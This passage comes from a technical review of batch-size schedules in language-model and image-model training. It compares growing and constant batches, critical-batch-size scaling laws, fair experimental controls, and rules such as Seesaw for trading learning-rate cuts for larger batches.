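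| Run | Steps saved | Training loss, pre-training | Training loss, mid-training | C4 | The Pile | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 2.7597 | 2.1521 | 1.0076 |
| Constant 1,024 | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 2.7622 | 2.1471 | 0.9999 |
| Constant 4,096 | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 2.7658 | 2.1586 | 1.0193 |

The run with a growing batch reached a slightly lower training loss than the small-batch control in 43% fewer steps. Its lead after mid-training was 0.0053, about half the difference the team had chosen to ignore when measuring the batch-size limit. The control did better on the Pile and on the test answers. Since there was only one run of each kind, the safest conclusion is that growing the batch saved many steps and did little or no harm.

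The result for the large-batch control is more surprising. It used 4,096 documents from the first step, when the measured limit was near zero, and still finished only 0.002 behind the small-batch control on training loss. Before mid-training it was actually ahead of it. So exceeding the limit early on cost very little over a run of this length, while saving three quarters of the steps. (The cost on the test answers was larger, about 0.019.)

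The growing run took about 89,000 steps, including mid-training, while a constant batch of 1,024 takes about 157,000. The growing run therefore averaged about 1,800 documents per batch. Merrill's team did not train a constant batch of that size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of growing the batch from that of using a moderately larger one throughout. Constant batches of 1,024 and 4,096 finished so close together that a constant 1,800 would probably have landed near them, leaving the growing run a lead of around 0.005.

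Ai2 has since used a longer ramp. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of about 2 trillion tokens in which the batch grew in seven stages from 1 million to about 25 million tokens. The final batch was about 50% larger than the level at which Merrill's limit flattened, but this was a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts network that uses only some of its weights for each token.

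Tao's team report that, under the square-root rule, the curvature of the loss curve visibly changed at the later batch-size increases, as if the effective learning rate had dropped a little. In further tuning runs, an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5, which raises the learning rate by only about 2% more per doubling, gave smoother transitions. McCandlish's team had also found exponents above one half for Adam, and suggested that Adam's running average of squared gradients reacts too slowly to a change in noise. That can't fully explain Ai2's run, because the average covers only about twenty steps and the change in curvature lasted for thousands. Tao's team present 0.53 as a setting that worked and offer no theory for it.

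### More data raises the limit, a bigger model barely does

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured how the critical batch size for a whole run depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights with Adam, set a target loss from a run with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per batch, and counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach it. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps, and so at most 20% more data, than perfect scaling would predict.

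The 20% limit is much stricter than McCandlish's, which allows 100% more data. On the same fitted curve, the 20% limit gives a batch size about a fifth as large as the 100% limit does, plus a small correction for the batch size used to set the target. Some published critical batch sizes are therefore several times larger than others only because they are defined differently.

When Zhang's team increased data and model size together, in the usual proportion of about 20 tokens per weight, the limit grew. With $N$ the number of weights in millions, it was $93.2\,N^{0.47}$ sequences, so a model eight times as large could use a batch about 2.7 times as large. To find out which of the two was responsible, they trained models of different sizes on the same 3 billion tokens. The limit then grew only as $N^{0.087}$, or about 20% for a model eight times as large. With the model fixed at 302 million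 weights and the amount of data varied, the limit in tokens followed

$$B^* = 22.91 \, D^{0.47}$$

where $D$ is the total number of training tokens. Four times the data allows a batch nearly twice as large. McCandlish's team had seen a related pattern in 2018, when recurrent models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss.

The formula fits Dang's measurements quite well, though Dang's team used different data and optimisers. For their 1.7 billion training tokens, it gives a batch limit of about 500,000 tokens. Their best losses rose by only 0.022 as the batch grew to 512,000 tokens, then by another 0.086 as it grew to 2 million. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) already uses the formula to plan batch sizes, subtracting 20% for safety and rounding down to a power of two. For its longest runs, of 152 billion tokens, the formula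 gives a limit of about 4.1 million tokens, which these adjustments reduce to about 2.1 million.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same exponent with a different method. Zhang's team kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over time, so a run could continue until it hit the target. Bergsma's team used the more usual schedule, in which the learning rate decays to zero and the length of the run must be set in advance. So for each batch size they trained on several amounts of data, fitted a curve of loss against data, and used it to estimate how much data that batch size would need to reach a given loss. They then fitted the trade-off formula to these estimates. The critical batch size, here in McCandlish's sense, grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data and did not depend on model size. The batch size with the lowest loss grew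 more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.4.

Earlier work predicted the largest batch size that doesn't waste data from the loss or the total computation. Bergsma's team found that those rules hold only while the model size, or the number of tokens per weight, stays fixed. When both varied, the batch sizes fell on a single line only when plotted against the amount of data.

In one of their experiments, the waste increased gradually with batch size. The validation losses below are for a model with 610 million weights trained on about 12 billion tokens, with batch size measured in sequences.

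| Batch size | Same settings for every batch | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

The loss hardly changes between 126 and 504, then rises faster with every doubling, so there is no clear threshold at which a batch becomes too large. At 8,064, tuning either setting recovers at most 0.032 of the 0.36 increase in loss. The small rise at 63 contradicts the theory, in which the smallest batch always uses the least data. Bergsma's team found that the formula fits poorly there, and Marek's finding about Adam's $\beta_2$ may partly explain the rise.

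A square-root law for the whole run is hard to reconcile with a limit that flattens out partway through. Merrill and colleagues tried to connect the two by assuming that the best constant batch is the average of the limit over the run. If the limit at token $t$ grows as $\sqrt{t}$, its average over $T$ tokens is two thirds of its final value, so the average grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as the law requires. If the limit grows only logarithmically or levels off, so does the average. They were unsure which form their measurements support, and noted that going over the limit may be worse than staying under it, which a plain average ignores.

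Both findings could be right over different ranges. Zhang's longest runs on the 302-million-weight model had a target loss reached after about 25 billion tokens, and Bergsma's largest model trained on about 100 billion. Merrill's measurements go past 500 billion. Applying the square-root law to a run of trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

### When the learning rate stays constant

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue that the trade-off formula $E = E_{\min}(1 + B/B_{\text{crit}})$ fails for many current language models. These models use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion weights at a constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early in training, smaller batches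 needed less data to reach a given loss, but later the larger batches needed less, which the formula rules out.

They replace it with a fitted curve that has two thresholds. Each target loss has a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches that loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both increase as the target loss falls, and their schedule for increasing the batch size during training is based on this trend.

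The scatter from gradient noise would explain the crossing. In the one-weight valley, SGD at a constant learning rate ends up about $\eta\sigma^2/(4B)$ above the bottom, and something similar should hold for the optimiser Zhou's team used, AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. A small batch makes quick progress per token until it reaches this floor, after which the loss falls further only with a larger batch or a lower learning rate. The team used the same learning rate, 0.0006, at every batch size, so the small batches ran with far more noise than they would have under a scaling rule.

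Their thresholds are therefore limits on batch size at a particular learning rate, measured before the learning-rate decay that would remove most of the scatter. They are useful partway through a long stretch at a constant learning rate, but they don't show that small batches end up worse in a finished run. Zhang's models also trained at a constant learning rate, but their weights were averaged, which cancels much of the scatter, and the old trade-off fitted those runs well.

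### Halving a predicted batch

The largest direct check of a predicted batch size is in Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts language model with 80 billion weights, trained with Muon. To choose the model's learning rate and batch size, Yandex trained models of about 5 billion and 10 billion weights on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens, fitted the loss as a function of both settings, and extrapolated the best values.

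For a run of 2 trillion tokens, the predicted batch was 16 million tokens. Yandex trained a second model with a batch of 8 million and a learning rate lower by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and its mean benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%. Of 59 benchmarks, ten improved significantly, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change. About three would change significantly by chance, so the improvement is probably real, although many benchmarks test similar things and each setting was run only once. Yandex concluded that the original batch was too large, the original learning rate was wrong, or both.

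They traced part of the problem to the loss. When they ranked models by loss on held-out training documents and by mean benchmark score, the two rankings agreed only 42% of the time. Loss on selected code, benchmark and web data agreed with the scores 87% to 94% of the time, and fitting the law to such data raised the predicted learning rate by more than half. Every limit described above is based on loss over ordinary text, so a limit based on what the model can do may be different. Similarly, in Merrill's results the constant small batch had the best score on test answers, even though the growing run had the lower training loss. In both cases, judging by loss led to a larger batch than judging by benchmarks.

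Zhang's formula gives a batch of about 14 million tokens for a run of 2 trillion, which is between the two sizes that Yandex tested. This agreement may be partly luck, because the formula comes from small models trained with Adam on far less data. In its main stage, the final Yandex model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens with a batch of 33 million, four times the size that did better in the test. The formula allows about 38 million for that much data.

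## What is a fair comparison between a growing and a constant batch?

Merrill compared growing and constant batches but did not include, as a control, a matched constant batch (a run with a fixed batch size equal to the growing schedule's average).

### Same data and same average, so same steps

If two runs process the same number of tokens, $D$, with the same average batch size, they take the same number of steps, $S$. For a given model, they also need about the same computation. They differ only in how they distribute the tokens across steps. A batch ramp is a schedule, fixed before training, that raises the batch size. Compared with a constant batch, it uses fewer tokens on each early step and more on each late one.

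If a ramp uses a share $f_i$ of the tokens at batch size $B_i$, that stage takes $f_i D / B_i$ steps. Adding up the stages gives the average:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{D}{S} = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / B_i}$$

The token-weighted average $\sum_i f_i B_i$ is always too high for a ramp, because the small-batch stages take more steps per token than the large-batch ones.

Averaging the batch size over tokens instead of steps can cause a large error. In Dang's runs on 1.7 billion tokens, a batch of 128,000 tokens gave 13,000 steps and a batch of 2 million gave 813. A ramp that spent the first 20% of the tokens at the small size and the rest at the large one would take 2,600 steps and then 650, or 3,250 in all, the same number as a constant batch of 512,000. The token-weighted average is about 1.7 million, and a constant run at that size would take only 1,000 steps.

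### The ramps of large language models

The ramp of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 model with 15 billion weights had three stages. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report*, list them with the time per step. I have added the number of steps, which follows from the sequence length of 4,096 tokens:

| Batch (sequences) | Tokens | Share of tokens | Steps | GPUs | Seconds per step |
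|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 200 billion | 2.5% | 127,000 | 768 | 0.57 |
| 768 | 200 billion | 2.5% | 64,000 | 1,536 | 0.58 |
| 1,152 | 7,600 billion | 95% | 1,611,000 | 2,304 | 0.64 |

The average batch size is about 1,084 sequences per step (8 trillion tokens over 1.80 million steps), or 1,123 if weighted by tokens. Both are close to the final batch size of 1,152 because the ramp ends early. A constant batch of 1,152 would have taken only 6% fewer steps.

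*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives a final batch of 3.2 million tokens and a training run of 300 billion tokens. According to Lau, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, the batch started at 32,000 tokens and grew linearly over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens of training.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the length of the batch-size ramp depended on the size of the model. If the batch rose in proportion to the tokens processed, a ramp over 12 billion tokens would take about 17,000 steps, so the first 4% of the data would get 16% of the steps. The average batch would then be between 2.8 and 3.1 million tokens, depending on the length of the ramp.

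Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a batch size of 4 million tokens at first, 8 million after 252 million tokens of training, and 16 million after 2.87 trillion. That schedule gives 1.15 million steps and an average batch of 13.5 million tokens. However, "252 million" is probably a slip for 252 billion. As printed, the first stage would end after 63 steps, when the learning rate was still in its 8,000-step warmup. With 252 billion, the run would take 1.19 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's learning-rate schedule, and the average batch would be 13.2 million tokens.

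A survey by Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, supplies the schedules of two Google models, PaLM and Chinchilla, which kept their small batches for longer:

| Model | Ramp | Average batch | Final batch | Extra steps over using the final batch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B | Three stages, the last from 5% of the tokens | 1,084 sequences | 1,152 | 6% |
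| GPT-3 | Linear over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens | 2.8 to 3.1 million tokens | 3.2 million | 5% to 15% |
| Llama 3 405B | Three stages, the last from 18% of the tokens | 13.2 to 13.5 million tokens | 16 million | 18% to 22% |
| PaLM 540B | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 sequences for 50,000, 65,000 and 140,000 steps | 1,486 sequences | 2,048 | 38% |
| Chinchilla 70B | Doubled halfway through the tokens | 2 million tokens | 3 million | 50% |

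For Nemotron-4, the matched constant batch (1,084) is only 6% smaller than the large one (1,152), which is less than a tenth of a doubling. The most harmful doubling in Dang's runs raised the best loss by 0.065, so the two constant batches would probably finish within 0.006 of each other in loss. The choice of control matters much more for Chinchilla, whose ramp took 50% more steps than a constant batch of 3 million would have.

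Meta's stated reasons for starting with a small batch and growing it were stability and efficiency, not closing a loss gap, and it reports few loss spikes. NVIDIA used a ramp again for a larger model, starting at 768 and then 1,536 sequences, according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It later dropped the practice, and the models in *Nemotron-H* (2025) trained on 15 and 20 trillion tokens with a constant batch of 768 sequences of 8,192 tokens. We can't tell from these runs whether a ramp lowers the loss, because a single production run has no control.

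### Four runs and the share of the gap closed

The question needs four runs on the same amount of data:

1. a small constant batch, the size at which the schedule starts
2. a large constant batch, the size at which it ends
3. the schedule itself
4. the matched constant batch

The small and large constant runs measure the loss gap at equal data. The share of it that the schedule closes is

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{schedule}}}{L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{small}}}$$

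where each $L$ is a final validation loss. The share is 0 if the schedule does no better than the large batch and 1 if it does as well as the small one. Putting the matched constant run's loss in place of $L_{\text{schedule}}$ gives the share that a moderate batch closes without any growth. The benefit of growing the batch is the difference between the two shares.

In Dang's results for Adam, the gap between 128,000 and 2 million tokens per batch was 0.163, and a constant batch of 512,000 closed 85% of it. If the ramp imagined earlier, with its average of 512,000, finished 0.128 ahead of the large constant batch, it would close 79% of the gap. That is slightly worse than its matched constant batch, and the ramp would have beaten the large batch because it took four times as many steps.

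The share of the gap closed is only useful when the gap is much larger than the noise. After mid-training, Merrill's growing run had closed 57% of the gap on the Pile, 60% on the test answers, 169% on C4 and 365% on training loss. The training-loss figure is so high because the two constant runs differed by only 0.002. Min found a standard deviation of up to 0.003 between repeated runs. With that much noise and a gap of 0.02, a share computed from single runs would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points. So it is worth reporting the losses themselves, and repeating the runs if the gap is small.

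### What can mislead

Lau and colleagues compared constant batches, a ramp with Nemotron-4's proportions, and adaptive schedules, which set the batch size from a quantity measured during the run. Every run processed 2 million sequences. These are the results for a model with 1.1 billion weights, with the share of the gap worked out from their losses:

| Run | Steps | Average batch | Best validation loss | Share of gap closed |
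|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4,096 | 489 | 4,096 | 3.817 | 100% |
| Constant 8,192 | 245 | 8,192 | 4.893 | 0% |
| Ramp: 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 | 269 | 7,439 | 4.367 | 49% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.05 | 261 | 7,676 | 5.671 | −72% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.075 | 267 | 7,521 | 5.704 | −75% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.08 | 270 | 7,415 | 5.113 | −20% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.085 | 274 | 7,312 | 4.256 | 59% |

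The ramp took 10% more steps than the constant batch of 8,192, and there was no constant run at 7,439, which would have matched the ramp's step count. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, that run would have reached a loss of about 4.75 and closed 14% of the gap. The other 35 percentage points that the ramp closed seem to come from growing the batch.

The learning rate is a more likely source of those points. All the runs used a peak rate of 0.0004, with no scaling for batch size. The warm-up lasted 20,000 sequences, which is two or three steps at batch 8,192 and about ten at 2,048. Goyal's ImageNet runs showed how much an abrupt start can hurt large-batch training, so the growing batch may have done better only because it started more gently.

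The results for a smaller model, with 300 million weights, also suggest poor tuning. The ramp reached 4.604 in 269 steps, while a constant batch of 2,048 reached 5.005 in 977 steps. The ramp closed 134% of the gap between constant batches of 2,048 and 8,192. Dang's tuned Adam run reached 3.478 in 813 steps on less than half as much text. The models and data differ, but the difference of 1.5 between Dang's run and the constant 2,048 run suggests that the constant runs were far from their best settings.

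Ideally, all four runs get their own search for a learning rate. A cheaper option is to tune only the constant run and reuse its rate for the schedule, as Li and colleagues did. They fixed the number of steps and the total data in advance, so the schedule's average equalled the constant batch by construction. Reusing the rate can only understate what the schedule could do, and they call the comparison "fair but conservative". They also took the constant run's rate from smaller runs and scaled it, so it may not have been the best one either. As a check, they repeated the comparison at peak rates of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and the schedule won each time. (How best to divide a fixed average between early and late steps is a separate question.)

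If a learning-rate schedule is defined over steps rather than tokens, a growing-batch run and a constant-batch run that share it can have different learning rates after the same number of tokens. Llama 3's learning rate decayed over steps. At step 600,000, halfway through the decay, the run had processed only about 40% of its tokens, while a matched run with a constant batch would have processed about half.

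Lau's team lists each run's lowest validation loss, estimated from 100 batches, which can differ from its final loss. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, especially for runs with noisier losses or more frequent evaluations. The final loss is the loss of the model one keeps.

The average batch size of an adaptive schedule is unknown until the run ends, so a researcher has to finish that run before training a constant batch to match. For the 300-million-weight model, thresholds of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.275 led to averages of 7,878, 2,373 and 7,965 sequences, so the average could not be predicted from the threshold. The run with threshold 0.25 had by far the lowest loss of the three, 3.361, but it also took 843 steps while the others took about 250. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best also gives the schedule more tuning than a constant run with a single learning rate.

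Lau and colleagues consider the number of steps in one comparison, where the ramp slightly beat their adaptive schedule on the small model. They attribute the ramp's advantage to its smaller average batch and extra steps. The same argument applies when either schedule beats the constant batch of 8,192.

**Equal steps** are a different test from equal data. For a schedule that switches from batch $B_1$ to $B_2$ after $P$ of its $D$ examples, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, count the steps as

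$$\frac{P}{B_1} + \frac{D - P}{B_2}$$

A later switch therefore means more steps on the same data. One of their large experiments raised the batch size from 640 to 1,280. Switching after 70% of the data gives an average batch size of 753, and switching after 10% gives 1,164, so the late switch gets 55% more steps. If the late switch reaches a lower loss, the extra steps may explain part of the improvement.

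Wang's team also plot the loss against steps, where a run that switches to large batches late soon matches one that used them throughout. The run that switched has used much less data by then, so it does better than the large-batch run at equal data. Someone short of time may care more about the comparison at equal steps.

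## Can a larger batch replace a smaller learning rate?

Nearly every training recipe lowers the learning rate during the run, because shorter steps reduce the scatter that gradient noise leaves around the bottom of a valley in the loss. In the one-weight valley, that scatter adds about $\eta\sigma^2/(4B)$ to the loss, so dividing the learning rate by five has the same effect as multiplying the batch size by five. If this also holds in real networks, a run can keep its learning rate fixed, increase its batch size and process the same data in far fewer steps.

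### Trading one for one

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, turned this into a recipe. (Samuel Smith also led the 2020 equal-step study of CIFAR-10.) They measure the noise in SGD by

$$g = \eta\left(\frac{D}{B} - 1\right) \approx \frac{\eta D}{B}$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples. With momentum $m$, they divide this by $1-m$. Wherever a schedule divides the learning rate by some factor, the recipe multiplies the batch by that factor instead. *AdaBatch* (2017), which appeared a month later, gives a similar derivation.

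The first test used a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ghost batch normalisation in groups of 128 images. The standard recipe trains for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and divides the learning rate by 5 after epochs 60, 120 and 160. Smith's team compared it with a schedule that multiplied the batch size by 5 at those points and kept the learning rate constant. They also tried a hybrid that raised the batch size at the first point and cut the learning rate at the other two, as someone with limited hardware might have to. Training loss and test accuracy, plotted against epochs, were almost identical for the three schedules. The same happened with plain SGD and with Nesterov momentum.

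They then tried to cut the number of steps further by starting with a larger batch, raising the learning rate or the momentum to keep the initial noise the same. The accuracies are medians over five runs:

| Schedule | Starting batch | Starting learning rate | Momentum | Steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling learning rate, constant batch | 128 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3 |
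| Growing batch | 128 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.2 |
| Growing batch, higher learning rate | 640 | 0.5 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.2 |
| Growing batch, higher learning rate and momentum | 3,200 | 0.5 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5 |

In the second row, the first 60 epochs take about 23,400 of the 29,000 steps. Growing the batch later can't lower that number, so further reductions have to come from a larger starting batch.

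The batch stopped growing at 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, and from there the learning rate fell instead. The noise approximation $g \approx \eta D/B$ holds only while the batch is a small part of the data. Its error is 10% at 5,120, but a third fivefold increase would have taken the batch to 16,000, where the exact formula gives about a third less noise than the approximation.

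The lower accuracy in the last row probably comes from how momentum builds up. The accumulated gradient starts at zero and takes roughly $B/(D(1-m))$ epochs to reach full size, which is 0.03 epochs for the original recipe but 3.2 epochs for a batch of 3,200 with momentum 0.98. The early steps are therefore too short, and later steps still use gradients from several epochs earlier.

These runs match the accuracy of the small batch, but that doesn't mean growing the batch helped. The 29,000-step schedule has an average batch of about 345 images. When Smith's team trained with larger constant batches and scaled the learning rate in proportion, accuracy started to fall only above a learning rate of about 0.4, which corresponds to a batch of 512. A constant batch of 345 would therefore probably have done as well as the growing one, and a constant batch of 512 needs only about 19,500 steps. The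 schedule with under 6,500 steps is better evidence for growth because its average batch, about 1,560, is well into the range where constant batches lost accuracy.

### Fewer steps on ImageNet

Smith's team trained Inception-ResNet-V2 on ImageNet with a starting batch of 8,192, following the 90-epoch schedule that Goyal's team had used, which cuts the learning rate tenfold three times. Two runs that kept the batch constant reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy. Two others raised the batch to 81,920 instead of making the first cut, then made the later cuts as usual, and reached 78.1% and 76.8%. Growing the batch reduced the number of steps from just over 14,000 to under 6,000. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower on average with the growing batch, but runs of the same kind differed by about a point, so two of each are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

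Later runs used a maximum batch of 65,536 images, about 5% of ImageNet, partly because this made training across many machines more stable. With higher momentum and a starting batch of 32,768, the network trained in under 2,500 steps and reached accuracies of 77.5% and 76.8%.

Smith's team also compared growing the batch with using a larger constant batch, training ResNet-50 on Google's TPUs. A constant batch of 8,192 reached 76.1% accuracy in just under 45 minutes on half of a TPU pod. Doubling the batch after epoch 30 and using the whole pod from then on also gave 76.1%, in under 30 minutes. A constant batch of 16,384 with twice the initial learning rate took 22 minutes but reached only 75.0%. Growing the batch therefore avoided the 1.1-point loss seen with the larger constant batch. However, the run with the growing batch took a third more steps than the run at 16,384, and its batch size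 averaged about 12,300, which the team did not try as a constant size.

The time saved also came from using more chips. The run with the growing batch spent 15 minutes on half the pod and 15 minutes on all of it, which is the same total chip time as 45 minutes on half the pod.

### Why Adam needs a different exchange

With Adam, the batch size affects the length of the step as well as its noise, because Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, and $v$ includes the noise. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Seesaw*, which gives a rule for replacing learning-rate cuts with larger batches. Where a schedule would halve the learning rate, the rule multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and doubles the batch.

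With SGD, two steps at learning rate $\eta/2$ and batch $B$ move the weights about as far, and with the same random error, as one step at learning rate $\eta$ and batch $2B$. This is the reasoning behind the linear rule, and it means that doubling the batch can replace halving the learning rate, as in the 2017 recipe.

For Adam they use a simpler stand-in, normalised SGD, which divides the whole gradient by its typical size:

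$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert g_t\rVert^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert g_t\rVert^2 = \lVert G\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

If the noise term is much larger than $\lVert G\rVert^2$, the square root is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, and the update is SGD with an effective learning rate of $\eta\sqrt{B}/\sigma$. Doubling the batch at the same $\eta$ would therefore raise the effective rate by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, but the SGD exchange requires it to stay the same. Setting $\eta'\sqrt{2B} = \eta\sqrt{B}$ gives $\eta' = \eta/\sqrt{2}$. The square-root rule gives the same result, because it multiplies the schedule's halved learning rate by $\sqrt{2}$ when the batch doubles.

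Suppose a run starts at a learning rate of 0.008 with 256 sequences per batch and halves the rate three times, with 1,024,000 sequences in each of the four stages. With a constant batch size, each stage takes 4,000 steps. The noise that reaches the weights is proportional to the effective rate divided by the batch size, and so to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. The last column gives $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, which is the same for both schedules.

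| Stage | Learning rate, constant batch | Learning rate, Seesaw | Batch, Seesaw | Steps, Seesaw | $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 256 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0057 | 512 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 2,048 | 500 | 0.0625 |

Seesaw takes 7,500 steps, while training with a constant batch size takes 16,000. Replacing each learning-rate cut with a batch increase of the same factor would keep the learning rate at 0.008 while the batch grew to 2,048, and the last stage would then be 2.8 times as noisy as it should be.

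A schedule can also split each cut between the learning rate and the batch size in other proportions. If it divides the rate by $\alpha$ and multiplies the batch by $\beta$ at each cut, the noise falls by a factor of $\alpha\sqrt{\beta}$, so every pair with $\alpha\sqrt{\beta} = 2$ should match a halving. One such schedule keeps the rate constant and quadruples the batch. It would save even more steps, but it doubles the effective rate at every cut, until the steps become too long and training diverges. Seesaw keeps the effective rate constant and is the fastest schedule that avoids this divergence.

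The proof behind the rule covers a linear model with noisy labels and shows only that the two schedules end with errors within a constant factor of each other. Wang and colleagues similarly find that, for SGD on a linear model, a constant learning rate with a well-chosen growing batch uses data as efficiently as a tuned learning-rate schedule and takes fewer steps. Theory of this kind can't rule out differences in loss of a few hundredths, which matter in pre-training, so the evidence has to come from training runs.

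### The match in language models

Meterez's team trained models with 150, 300 and 600 million weights using AdamW on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Their baseline was a constant batch with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. Seesaw followed the same curve in small increments. Each time the cosine rate had fallen by another factor of 1.1, Seesaw divided its own rate by $\sqrt{1.1}$ and multiplied the batch by 1.1. At each starting batch the team tried four learning rates and kept the one that was best for the baseline, so Seesaw got no tuning of its own. These are the final validation losses, with the starting batch in sequences of 1,024 tokens:

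| Weights | Starting batch | Constant batch | Seesaw | Seesaw minus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 128 | 3.0282 | 3.0208 | −0.0074 |
| 150 million | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 | −0.0007 |
| 150 million | 512 | 3.0696 | 3.0687 | −0.0009 |
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.1214 | 3.1318 | +0.0104 |
| 300 million | 128 | 2.8531 | 2.8452 | −0.0079 |
| 300 million | 256 | 2.8591 | 2.8561 | −0.0030 |
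| 300 million | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 | +0.0004 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 2.9369 | 2.9490 | +0.0121 |
| 600 million | 256 | 2.6904 | 2.6883 | −0.0021 |
| 600 million | 512 | 2.6988 | 2.6944 | −0.0044 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 | +0.0004 |

The largest difference is about 0.012. Seesaw is ahead in seven of the eleven comparisons and behind in all three at the largest batch. The match also held for the 150-million-weight model with tuned weight decay and with four times as much data.

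Seesaw saved about 36% of the steps. In the limit of many small cuts, it takes a fraction of the baseline's $T$ steps equal to the average height of the cosine curve:

$$\int_0^T \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) dt = \frac{2T}{\pi} \approx 0.64\,T$$

The saving is well below half because the cosine rate doesn't fall to half its peak, and so the batch doesn't double, until two thirds of the way through the data. As on ImageNet, fewer steps shorten the run only if there are enough processors to handle the larger batches in the same time per step.

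### Where the match fails

The derivation holds only when noise dominates the gradient, which is no longer true at large batch sizes. Meterez and colleagues put the critical batch size of their 150-million-parameter model at about 256 sequences. When they started training at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192, Seesaw did worse than the cosine baseline, by a margin that grew with the batch size.

A one-weight example shows why. Without gradient noise, normalised SGD moves the weight by exactly $\eta$ at every step, however steep the slope. If the weight is 0.03 from the minimum and $\eta$ is 0.1, it jumps to 0.07 on the other side, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating. A larger batch can't help because there is no noise to remove. Only a smaller learning rate brings the weight closer to the minimum.

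Growing the batch too fast also hurts, as the theory predicts. The 150-million-weight models tended to do worse when each learning-rate cut was replaced by quadrupling the batch at a constant learning rate. Doubling the batch at a constant learning rate, which works for SGD, did much worse than both Seesaw and the baseline.

Other experiments with Adam fit the one-for-one exchange better. When Smith's team ran their three CIFAR-10 schedules with Adam, the test accuracies again stayed close together. This may be because the average $v$ changes slowly. With their $\beta_2$ of 0.999, it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, but the stage at batch 3,200 lasts only about 625. For much of that stage, Adam would still be dividing by the noise level of the smaller batch, which makes it behave more like SGD. Tao and colleagues give this lag as one of two reasons why Adam has no universal rule. The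 other is that the best learning rate stops rising once the batch is large enough, so the exponent of one half is only a local approximation. Still, when *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) tested AdamW at several batch sizes, learning rates transferred between them with the square-root rule but not without it.

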